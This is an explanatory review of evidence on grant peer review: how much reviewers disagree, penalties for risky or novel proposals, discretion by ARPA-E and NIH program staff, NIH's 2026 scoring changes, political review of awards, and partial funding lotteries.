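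Differences in how harshly reviewers score explain little of their disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score lay from the average for the same application. The typical distance was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, and adjusting for each reviewer's harshness or leniency reduced it by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer responded to it.

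Reviewers disagree partly because they weigh the criteria differently. Suppose a proposal is original but has a weak analysis plan. On a scale where lower is better, a reviewer who cares most about new ideas gives it a 2, while one who cares most about rigor gives it a 6. Reviewers may also differ in how much risk they will accept. Averaging many reviewers' scores produces a stable compromise, but the funder still decides whose values count by choosing whom to invite. Guthrie and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers from research, practice and policy had an intraclass correlation of only 0.12.

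Reviewers also know different things. Suppose one of four reviewers gives a proposal an 8, on a scale where lower is better, because they know that a key reagent doesn't work, while the others each give it a 2. The average of 3.5 dilutes the one opinion that should have decided the matter. Discussion should work better than averaging here, provided that the others can recognize who is right.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, although the researchers had expected specialists to agree more. Differences in knowledge could explain this, as specialists may notice different problems or hold opposing views on unsettled questions in their field. Funders may also send specialists the most difficult applications. Boudreau argues that such disagreement is normal for research at the edge of what is known, where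 experts have fewer shared standards. Some funders suspect that a split panel is a sign of unusual work.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from mood, fatigue and other accidents of the day. The same reviewer might give the same proposal a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday. Averaging scores across reviewers works well against this, because one reviewer's accidents are unrelated to another's. The Norwegian data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from such accidents and how much from differences in knowledge or values.

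Training might help when reviewers misunderstand the scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, found that a short video made the scores of 75 public health professors more consistent. But the professors rated brief descriptions that had a correct score, which real proposals lack. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, which found no clear evidence that any method works.

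Averaging reviewers' scores cannot remove errors that the reviewers share. If most scientists in a field overrate a fashionable technique, the average score from a hundred of them will overrate it more consistently than the average from three. The Spearman–Brown formula would give the larger panel a nearly perfect reliability, but its forecasts would be no better than the field's shared opinion.

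Disagreement among reviewers also explains only part of why scores correlate weakly with citations. Across all NIH applications, that correlation is perhaps 0.19, if scores and outcomes are normally distributed. If the scores have a reliability of 0.61, using an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise the correlation only to about 0.24. Pier's experiment suggests that the final scores of NIH panels are much less reliable than that. With a reliability of 0.30, for example, the correlation would rise to about 0.35. In either case, scores would leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

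## Experiments on what reviewers reward and penalize

Larger panels cannot correct a bias that most reviewers share, and many scientists believe that reviewers are biased against risky research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, note that this is one of the most widely accepted claims about science funding, yet surprisingly little evidence supports it.

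They also separate risk from novelty. A novel project departs from earlier work, while a risky one may well fail. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test. Making human insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s relied on existing gene-splicing techniques, but the teams faced serious technical obstacles. Reviewers could welcome novelty and still dislike risk, or the reverse.

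### Novel proposals and familiar topics

Funders usually choose reviewers for their expertise, so specialists and generalists may read different kinds of proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random. They worked with a US medical school on a competition that drew 150 short proposals about hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 (best). Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names, and the reviewers worked alone.

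Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to a reviewer's own field by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer generally was. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the difference in knowledge must have caused the difference in scores. The effect is large, given that scores varied by only about 1.7 points once the researchers had removed differences between proposals and between reviewers.

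Ranking the 150 proposals by the scores of their closest reviewers, instead of by the average score from all reviewers, moved them by an average of 32 places. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the 32-place shift was probably noise, since the closest reviewers were only a few of those who scored each proposal.

Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws than because they want to mark down rivals. Rivalry doesn't fit the pattern well, because scores fell steadily as reviewers got closer to the topic, with no sudden drop among the very closest. Close reviewers also weren't especially hard on novel proposals, which would have threatened their own work the most. If specialists do notice more flaws, an applicant whose proposal happens to go to specialists is at a disadvantage against one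 whose proposal goes to generalists.

They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. All else being equal, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Among the less novel proposals, however, a little more novelty improved the score. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, so reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

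This result is less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The researchers controlled for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as length and the number of figures. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 evaluations each. They also acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have had worse prospects, which would make the low scores fair, and they did not track what the projects produced.

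### When a reviewer describes a risk

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, used invented proposals to test how reviewers react to risk. They recruited 605 scientists, about 95% of whom had recently reviewed for NIH. Each read two summaries of 300 to 400 words, written as if by another member of an NIH panel, and scored them from 1 (best) to 9. One summary described an excellent proposal with no weaknesses. The other described an investigator with little experience of leading research, an approach that lacked pilot studies, or both.

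Compared with the flawless proposal, 65% of reviewers gave a worse score to the proposal with an inexperienced investigator, 79% to the one with a risky approach, and 88% to the one with both. In a statistical model, the odds of a worse overall score were 15 times higher for the inexperienced investigator, 22 times for the risky approach and 36 times for both. These estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 3 to 66.

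None of this shows that the reviewers were biased. The risky proposals offered no greater reward than the safe one, so even a reviewer who cared only about expected results should have preferred the safe one. A test of bias would need a risky proposal with a larger possible reward than the safe one.

Reviewers also gave worse marks to the research environment in the risky versions, although its description was the same in all of them. They rated the investigator lower when only the approach was risky. Ratings of importance and innovation had less influence on the overall score when a proposal contained a risk. Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this was partly because the summaries described the risks more specifically than the benefits. Reviewers read that toxic side effects in the first experiments would prevent the later ones, but about the benefits they read only that the work had high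 potential for patients. Real proposals may have the same imbalance, since an applicant can usually say more precisely how an experiment might fail than what its success would lead to.

Reviewers also disagreed more about the risky proposals than about the safe one. A personality test meant to measure risk tolerance did not predict their overall scores. In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers’ Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling propose training reviewers to consider risks as possible assets, but did not test this.

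### How scientists respond to disagreement

If risky proposals divide reviewers, their success depends partly on how reviewers respond to each other's opinions. Lane and colleagues (2022) studied this in two experiments with real submissions to research award competitions. Reviewers scored each submission independently, then saw scores from others. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, low scores from others lowered reviewers' own scores more than high scores raised them.

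This asymmetry can hurt a disputed proposal even if no reviewer dislikes risk itself. Suppose one proposal gets an 8 and a 4 out of 10, and another gets two 6s, so both average 6. After the reviewers see each other's scores, the one who gave the 8 lowers it by 1.5 points, while the one who gave the 4 raises it by only 0.5. The disputed proposal now averages 5.5 and ranks below the other, which stays at 6 because its reviewers already agreed.

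Scientists seem to treat disagreement differently when they judge a panel's scores without being on the panel. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical scientists with recent NIH grants to act as the official who decides what to fund. In each of four rounds, the scientists ranked four projects with real titles and abstracts but invented scores from 30 reviewers. The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen from 33% to about 51%. Raising the variance by one standard deviation, with the average unchanged, increased it to about 35%.

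The scientists therefore liked some disagreement among reviewers, but only enough to accept an average score 0.1 points worse for one more unit of variance. They did not favor projects that split reviewers into two opposing camps. They liked disagreement more when a project was close to their own research, and had almost no preference for it when the project was far from their research. Unlike the reviewers in Lane's experiments, they gave very good and very bad scores about equal weight.

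In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could keep only three. They tended to drop a project whose reviewers disagreed more than those of the projects they kept. When the budget instead grew to cover a fifth project, they showed no preference for projects with more disagreement. This partly supports former NIH director Francis Collins's view that tight budgets make peer review more conservative.

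Carson and colleagues estimated that following the scientists' preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if the funder relied on scientists close to the topic. They had no data on whether disputed projects turn out better. The choices were hypothetical, only about 9% of the scientists they contacted took part, and the survey showed a measure of disagreement next to each average, which may have encouraged people to use it. The most cautious use of the result would be to treat disagreement as a tiebreaker between projects with equal averages.

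### Risk and the renewal of NIH grants

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for a penalty in real decisions. They followed 103,164 periods of funding under R01 and similar NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and checked whether NIH renewed each grant for another period. About 45% were renewed. Because scientists disagree about what counts as risk, they used four measures, all based on the papers each grant had produced:

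- **Extreme outcomes** compares the grant's most cited paper with its least cited one. A grant with one paper at the 98th percentile for citations and another at the 5th scores higher than a grant whose papers are all near the 60th.
- **Disruption** is high when later scientists cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work.
- **Pivoting** is the share of keyword pairs in the grant's papers that were new to the investigator, judged by the previous five years.
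- **Standing out** is the share of keyword pairs that no other scientist funded by the same institute, panel and year had proposed to study.

On every measure, risky grants were renewed less often than safe ones with similar investigators, institutions and panels. The table gives the differences in percentage points. "Middle" means the 80% of grants between the two extremes.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth compared with the middle | Gap between safest and riskiest |
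|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

More than half of each gap comes from the safest grants doing unusually well. For disruption, the share is four-fifths, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than slightly less disruptive ones. NIH's system seems to have favored cautious work more than it punished bold work, although the effect on a scientist competing for a fixed budget would be much the same.

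Grants whose papers used newer combinations of keywords were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often. This seems to contradict the medical school experiment, but the two teams measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had ever published. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted those that had first appeared anywhere in the past three years, so a scientist who quickly joined a fashionable new field would count as novel. The NIH reviewers were also judging work that had already produced papers, while the medical school's reviewers had only a proposal.

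The renewal gaps are limited as evidence about forecasting because the measures describe how the first period of research turned out. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that the next period would have been about as risky. At renewal, a risky project that was worth trying but failed can look much like a bad idea. Some investigators may also not have applied again. The researchers controlled for many differences between grants, but they describe their results as correlations, not proof that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

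The true penalty could also be larger, because the sample leaves out grants that produced no papers and proposals that NIH never funded. Scientists who expect panels to dislike risk may not submit their boldest ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private program, in which 78% said they would change their research substantially if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

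Some penalty may be justified. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that scientists can be overconfident about their own projects, and that a public agency has to show steady results to the politicians who pay for it. They therefore looked for signs that the penalty was too large. They reasoned that a funder should be most willing to take risks where it knows least, such as on new investigators and new areas of research. On most measures, the penalty was instead larger for new investigators and new areas, though in new areas it was clearly larger only for pivoting and standing out.

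Their other evidence comes from the grants that NIH renewed. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants that are renewed should do better than the safe ones. Later patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, but for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed once the researchers controlled for what the grant had produced in its first period.

But risky grants can do better on average even when a panel holds all grants to the same standard. Suppose a panel renews any grant it expects to earn at least 10 patent citations. If the safe grants that pass are expected to earn between 10 and 14, and the risky ones between 10 and 30, the risky group will have the higher average. A better test would compare only the risky and safe grants that barely passed. The patent evidence is consistent with an excessive penalty on risk but doesn't establish one.

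### Whether specialists predict better

The medical school experiment showed that specialists are harsher, but it did not show whether they are right. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, compared individual reviewers' scores with later results, using 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, from 2012 to 2018. The researchers used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's own papers, and counted the closest quarter of the evaluations as expert. By this standard, an endocrinologist might be an expert on treating pre-diabetes but not on bowel cancer.

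Experts' scores predicted how funded projects turned out, but other reviewers' scores had no significant relation to any of the four outcomes: publications, citations, citations adjusted for field, and public attention. When an expert's score placed a project one-fifth of the ranking lower, the project had about 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* did not predict better than others, so knowing the topic mattered more than prestige.

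The effect on citations is suspiciously large. If it compounded over the four steps from the best fifth of scores to the worst, citations would fall by more than 90%. The estimate includes a correction for the missing results of rejected proposals. This correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded but is unrelated to the projects' quality. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, busy months coincided with calls for a different kind of research. Experts still predicted better than other reviewers when the researchers left out the correction, so that finding is more reliable than the size of the effect.

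Franzoni and colleagues also measured how far off each forecast was. They divided the scores and the later results into fifths, so a project with a score in the top fifth and results in the middle fifth had an error of two. Experts made larger errors on average than other reviewers. They were more accurate when they gave poor scores and less accurate when they gave the best ones. A funder might conclude that it should trust experts' poor scores more than their top scores.

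Part of this pattern could arise without any difference in judgment, because the projects that experts had reviewed did worse on average on all four outcomes. Low scores for such a group would often be right and high scores often wrong, whoever gave them. Franzoni and colleagues also cite a study of NIH panels by Li (2017) that found the opposite pattern. Panels whose permanent members knew the applicant's earlier work were better at recognizing strong proposals, but no better at recognizing weak ones.

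Experts at the foundation gave slightly better scores than other reviewers, while the medical school reviewers closest to a proposal's topic gave worse ones. At the foundation, staff chose who reviewed each proposal, and reviewers usually considered the applicant's qualifications. Specialists may find more faults in an anonymous plan and still be generous to a colleague whose work they know. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate the importance of their own field or try to direct money toward it.

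### Average projects and exceptional ones

Experts' favorites might also disappoint so often because some are risky. Franzoni and colleagues considered this explanation and found that experts did not generally favor novel proposals. But experts could still have favored risky projects that used familiar ideas.

Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on what the funder wants to predict. Suppose a safe project always earns 100 citations, while a bold one has a 90% chance of earning 20 and a 10% chance of earning 2,000. A reviewer who always prefers the safe project will pick the more cited project 90% of the time. Yet 100 safe projects would earn 10,000 citations in total, while 100 bold ones would earn about 21,800. A funder that supports hundreds of projects can absorb the failures, unlike a scientist whose laboratory depends on one grant.

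Franzoni and colleagues sorted results into fifths, which favors cautious reviewers. An expert whose ten favorite projects included one breakthrough and nine failures would look like a poor forecaster, even if those ten together were the funder's best investment.

Funding bold projects in general is also easier than knowing which of them will succeed. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for highly novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for others. They ask whether reviewers can perceive that such a project might turn out either very well or very badly. Reviewers disagreed more about Gallo and Schmaling's risky proposals, but those proposals had no chance of an unusually large success. Disagreement might still help identify exceptional projects. Testing this would require individual reviewers' scores and the projects' later results, and Carson and colleagues report that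 NIH has been unwilling to release such scores.

Studying rare successes also requires very large samples. If one project in 200 is exceptional, a study of 1,000 grants will contain about five. If projects in the better-scored half were twice as likely to be exceptional, that half would have three or four of them and the other half one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Novo Nordisk data include only about 1,000 funded proposals.

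In a far larger sample, Li and Agha found that better scores were linked to the most highly cited papers. This is the best evidence that panels can recognize some exceptional projects in advance. Panels may still penalize risk, because a panel could correctly identify the best of the proposals it is willing to fund while rejecting others that would have done even better. Neither Li and Agha nor Azoulay and Greenblatt could count those rejected proposals.

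## Program managers who choose projects themselves

A funder that suspects its panels of rejecting good but risky proposals can let one person overrule them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, gives its program managers this power. The US later set up similar agencies for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and the UK has its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

The best quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E, which asks outside experts to score every full proposal and then lets its own staff decide. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the projects that staff chose with those they would have chosen by score alone.

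### How the model works

ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as program directors for three-year terms. A director picks a technical problem, sets targets and announces a competition. For example, a battery program that began in 2010 aimed for electric-car batteries that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour. A typical lithium-ion system then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour.

Applicants first submit a short concept paper, which outside experts review. The agency encourages some applicants to write a full proposal with a budget, a timeline and milestones. A new set of reviewers scores each full proposal, the applicant may answer their criticisms, and the director recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency makes the formal decision but almost always follows the recommendation. The battery program selected nine of its 74 full proposals. The agency then agrees on milestones with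 each team, and the director follows the team's progress and can seek to change the team's budget or end the project. According to ExecutiveGov, ARPA-E also holds an open competition every three years to find ideas that its focused programs have missed.

When one director chooses the projects, a proposal that excites them can win even if most reviewers dislike it. But no one else's judgment offsets the director's errors, so a director who overrates a technique may fund it several times. Goldstein and Kearney argue that short terms encourage boldness because directors have no long career at the agency to protect with safe choices.

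A director also knows more about the competition than any reviewer. The median outside reviewer at ARPA-E wrote six reviews, while the director sees every proposal, all the reviews and the applicants' replies. Staff told Goldstein and Kearney that directors may give less weight to a reviewer whose expertise is far from the topic or who scores everything harshly.

Seeing all the proposals matters because the highest-rated projects may not make the best set. Suppose the two top-rated battery proposals each have a 30% chance of success but depend on the same new material, so they will succeed or fail together. A third proposal uses unrelated chemistry and has a 20% chance. Funding the top two gives a 30% chance of at least one success, while funding one of them and the third gives a 44% chance.

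The power to stop projects makes the first choice less important. Suppose a funder has $30 million, and each project costs $1 million a year for three years and has a 20% chance of success. If every project runs to the end, the funder can fund ten and expect two successes. Now suppose the manager can identify three-quarters of the failures after one year and stops them. The average project then costs only $1.8 million, so the funder can start about 17 and expect more than three successes without getting better at choosing projects.

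A funder could adopt any of these changes without the others. DARPA combines them, so the successes its supporters cite, such as its early work on the internet and satellite navigation, do not show that its managers choose well. The managers may instead be good at running projects, or the agency may have funded enough bold projects for a few to succeed.

### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals to ARPA-E's focused programs from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5 (best). Within a program, a proposal with an average score one point higher was 19 percentage points more likely to be selected, so the scores either had some influence on program directors or partly matched their own views. The difference would have been 47 points if directors had simply funded the proposals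 with the best scores.

The researchers then identified the funded projects that would have lost under a strict ranking by average score, and called them "promoted". If a program funded nine projects, for example, any of them without one of the nine best average scores was promoted. Of the 165 projects that had ended before 2016, 55% were promoted. Random selection would have produced about 69%.

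Some promoted projects may have scored poorly only because of who happened to review them, so directors did not necessarily ignore their reviewers more often than not. A second panel would also have rejected many of the first panel's choices. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.20, and two panels of three reviewers each fund 31% of the same proposals, each panel will reject about half of the other's choices. If the reliability is 0.34, as in the NIH preliminary scores that Erosheva and colleagues studied, each will still reject about 40%.

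Directors tended to favor proposals that divided reviewers. If one proposal got three scores of 3.5 and another got 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, their averages would be equal, but the second would be about 14 percentage points more likely to win. This result is not robust, because it lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust finding was that a high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score did little to hurt it. Directors seem to have wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer and tolerated critics.

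Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments instead. Goldstein and Kearney searched the comments for 15 words, including "novel", "risky" and "unproven". Only "creative" clearly predicted selection after they accounted for the average score. It appeared in just 2% of reviews, and testing 15 words could produce one such result by chance.

They also checked whether promoted projects did worse than the others. They recorded whether each project had produced a publication, a patent application or "market engagement", which includes private investment, a new company or a commercial product. The comparison accounts for program, type of organization and award size. The intervals in the table are approximate and are calculated from the standard errors they report.

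| Result by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. If scores correlated with results at 0.2, promoted projects would have been perhaps 10 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, a gap that a study of this size would usually fail to detect.

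The low scores that directors overlooked may have been justified. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average, the projects that directors promoted were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. They ran 15 such comparisons, so chance could explain the result. But a lone critic sometimes knows about a real flaw, and a director who looks only for enthusiastic reviews will miss it.

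If promoted projects did just as well as the others, directors may have recognized the best of the low-scored proposals. But the scores may also have predicted so little that a random choice among those proposals would have done equally well. To tell which, researchers would need to know how the proposals that directors passed over would have turned out. Wang makes a related criticism, that the study does not compare directors' choices with other rules for spending the same money.

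The study also covers only the first few years of technologies that may need decades to affect the energy system. A few very large successes could eventually outweigh many failures, but those successes may never come. Kearney had a stake in the subject too, as an investor at a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

### Exceptions at NIH and the National Science Foundation

NIH staff have long had the power to fund applications out of score order. *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha's study of funded NIH grants, found that review panels had ranked about 1% of them, roughly 1,400 grants, in the bottom half. Among these grants, those with worse scores received more citations, the reverse of the usual pattern, even after Li and Agha accounted for the field, the year and the applicant's background. They concluded that when program officers make rare exceptions, they find applications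 that turn out better than their scores suggest.

An official probably needs a stronger reason to fund an application at the 80th percentile than one at the 55th, which could explain why the worst-scored exceptions did best. The data do not include the officials' reasons. An official might have spotted an idea that the panel undervalued. The applicant might instead have fixed a flaw after the review, in which case the panel was right about the plan it saw.

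Staff who do well with a few exceptions also might not do as well with many. Suppose an official reads 100 poorly scored applications, is convinced by one, and sees some promise in 20 others. Funding only the convincing one could produce an impressive record, but that record wouldn't show how well the official would do by funding all 21, because most of those choices would rest on much weaker judgments. Out-of-order awards made up about 15% of the grants that Lindner and Nakamura studied, so Li and Agha's result covers only the most extreme exceptions.

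From 1990 to 2006, NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research let its staff make such bets by funding short projects without outside review. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes an evaluation of the program that NSF commissioned. Scientists usually discussed an idea with an NSF official before submitting a proposal a few pages long. In fiscal year 2005, 76% of these proposals won funding, more than three times the rate for externally reviewed proposals, because the conversations had filtered out unsuitable ideas.

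Staff made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million in total. Using citations, interviews and a survey, Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. They had expected significant results from about 10% of projects and spectacular ones from 1%. They took the high success rate as a sign that officials were still avoiding risk.

By that reasoning, almost any success rate would count against the staff, because a high one shows timidity and a low one shows poor judgment. The rate would be more informative if compared with the rate for similar ideas that went through ordinary review, but the evaluation had no control group. The survey also relied on people who had awarded or received the grants.

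The evaluation offers more convincing evidence that staff made little use of their freedom. An internal review in 2001 found that these grants took up about 0.6% of NSF's operating budget, although the rules allowed 5%. Wagner and Alexander suggest that the agency may not have rewarded officials for taking risks. ARPA-E's directors did use their freedom, so an agency's culture may matter as much as formal authority. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) likewise links ARPA-E's willingness to take risks to its culture of openness and empowerment.

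### Letting scientists change course

A funder can also leave decisions after the award to the scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

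The panel's forecast was wrong, but it did little harm because Capecchi could ignore it. But scientists who ignore good advice and fail rarely become famous examples, so Azoulay and colleagues looked for broader evidence at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. HHMI appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and encourages them to abandon approaches that are not working. Those it does not renew get two more years of support while they look for other money. A typical NIH R01 grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

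Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment. After appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues saw these "flops" as a sign that HHMI had encouraged riskier research.

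But if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. The citation results therefore look more like an overall improvement, or greater attention to work of the same quality, than like accepting more failures to get more successes. HHMI investigators also changed topics more and used more novel combinations of ideas, judging by the keywords on their papers, which is better evidence of exploration.

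Because HHMI did not appoint scientists at random, it may have chosen people with promise that their records did not show. Its appointments also brought money, prestige and talented students. The comparison provides little evidence about program managers' ability to choose projects, since HHMI picks people through a formal selection process and then lets them direct their own research. At most, it shows the value of time and freedom after selection.

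The other funders in these studies also chose projects for reasons that researchers could not fully observe. In a fairer test, a program would randomly split its proposals into two groups, let a director choose from one, fund the top-ranked proposals in the other, and compare the results some years later. Funding a random sample of the proposals that directors reject would also show whether directors choose better than chance.

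### NIH gives its staff more say

NIH has given staff judgment a larger role throughout the agency. Its Unified Funding Strategy took effect with the January 2026 council round. NIH (2025) tells institutes to stop using paylines and to consider everything the reviewers wrote, the range of topics the institute supports, applicants' career stages and existing NIH funding, and the geographic spread of grants. It also asks institutes to publish their funding policies and consider how to document their decisions.

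Some of these aims do not involve predicting results. Suppose an official passes over an application at the 8th percentile to fund one at the 20th from a state that receives little NIH funding. The official may agree with the panel about which project will be cited more. Later citations would then show how many citations were given up to spread grants more widely, but not whether the official had judged the science badly.

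The strategy also adopts only part of the ARPA model. It gives staff more influence over selection but does not set up three-year terms, programs built around technical targets, or routine use of milestones and early stopping. NIH staff will therefore have fewer chances than an ARPA-E director to correct a poor choice.

NIH's August 2026 proposal to report categories instead of scores would go further. Panels would still score applications, but even institute leaders and advisory councils would not see the final scores. The top 25% would be labeled "most competitive" and the next 25% "competitive". Staff would still see the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria. NIH argues that this would reduce the emphasis on a single number and let staff use their own expertise more fully.

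NIH funded 13% of applications in 2025. At that rate, a top category containing the best-scoring 25% would hold about twice as many applications as NIH could fund. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with results and both are normally distributed. Funding the top 13% by score would then improve average results by about 0.33 standard deviations over a random draw from all applications, while choosing at random within the top 25% would improve them by about 0.25. To make up the difference, staff judgments would need a correlation of only about 0.09 with results within the top category.

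This is a low standard, although the studies of discretion do not show whether NIH staff would meet it. Staff who see the scores could combine them with their own judgment, so hiding the scores improves decisions only if staff would otherwise rely on them too heavily. NIH believes that they do, and says that a working group reviewed research on how well scores predict results, along with the agency's own data.

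Comments on the proposal closed on October 13, 2026, and NIH said it would publish an analysis of them. In early November, the Open Research Funders Group, an association of funders, objected to the proposal in *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The group warned that broad categories would have unintended consequences and leave some researchers better informed than others. It could not tell how staff would weigh and document factors other than peer review, and it asked NIH to release the evidence behind the proposal. As alternatives, it suggested that NIH report how uncertain each score is, experiment with partial lotteries, and run pilots before changing the whole agency.

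A pilot would also make the effects easier to measure, because NIH's funding has changed in other ways too. An opinion piece in The Scientist (2026) reports that the number of R01 and similar awards fell from 7,720 in fiscal year 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. It attributes the decline mainly to NIH paying for several years of a grant in advance, and predicts only brief delays from the new strategy. If grants from 2026 turn out better or worse than earlier ones, staff judgment will be only one possible reason.

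In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger and NIH reviewer, suspects that staff already chose this way in fiscal year 2026. DrugMonkey reports that staff were free to fund applications in a new category, "Not Discussed, but Competitive", which recently covered roughly the middle third of applications. NIH had also gone from funding nearly every application up to about the 9th percentile to doing so only up to about the 4th. The claim about staff choices relies partly on the blogger's memory of how one panel scored its applications.

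DrugMonkey also expects reviewers to adapt. The blogger thinks almost all of them already adjust their scores to get the decision they want. If staff cannot see the final scores, reviewers may try to influence staff through the critiques, perhaps by using phrases the administration favors. At ARPA-E, proposals that reviewers called "creative" were more likely to win funding. Once reviewers know that a word helps, they will use it more often and it will carry less information.

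However, hiding the scores from officials could make the scores easier to study. Lindner and Nakamura pointed out that hand-picked exceptions distort studies of funded grants. Officials who don't know the scores could not compensate for them as directly, although the critiques would give them a rough idea of what the scores were. NIH would still have the scores, so researchers could later compare them with results if the agency gave them access.

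### When political appointees review awards

On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed another kind of discretion, in which political appointees would review grant decisions to check whether projects advance the president's priorities and would have more authority to overrule the agencies. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding* (2026), an essay by a scientist who reviews for NIH, the proposal had drawn nearly 500,000 comments by July 13. OMB said it wanted to improve transparency and oversight of federal money. Scientists warned that politics could displace judgments of merit.

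Supporters of such oversight can argue that elected officials are entitled to decide what public research is for. Congress did this when it told ARPA-E to reduce energy imports and greenhouse gas emissions. But ARPA-E left the choice among proposals that served those goals to technical experts, who design the programs, compare the competing plans and work with the chosen teams. An appointee who checks awards against the president's priorities need not do any of this, so ARPA-E's record is not evidence that appointees would choose well.

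The proposal also puts at risk a benefit of peer review that has little to do with prediction. Goldstein and Kearney note that some defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence. A funder could keep its panels for that reason even after finding that their scores barely predict citations.

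## Lotteries, golden tickets and other rules for choosing

If scores barely separate the proposals near the funding line, a funder could draw lots among them instead of leaving the choice to staff. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and the funder then draws the winners at random from the rest. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall proposed this for NIH. If NIH could fund 10% of applications, the top 20% to 30% might enter the draw. Losing applications could enter the next draw four months later, and each scientist could enter only one application at a time. Panels would no longer meet to debate rankings.

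The loss from drawing lots depends on how many proposals enter the draw. The table assumes that a funder can pay for 10% of applications, that scores have a correlation of 0.2 with results across all applications, and that both are normally distributed.

| Who enters the draw | Gain over a draw from all applications, in standard deviations | Share of the gain from strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the top 10% win outright) | 0.35 | 100% |
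| Top 20% | 0.28 | 80% |
| Top 30% | 0.23 | 66% |
| Top 60% | 0.13 | 37% |
| All but the bottom 10% | 0.04 | 11% |

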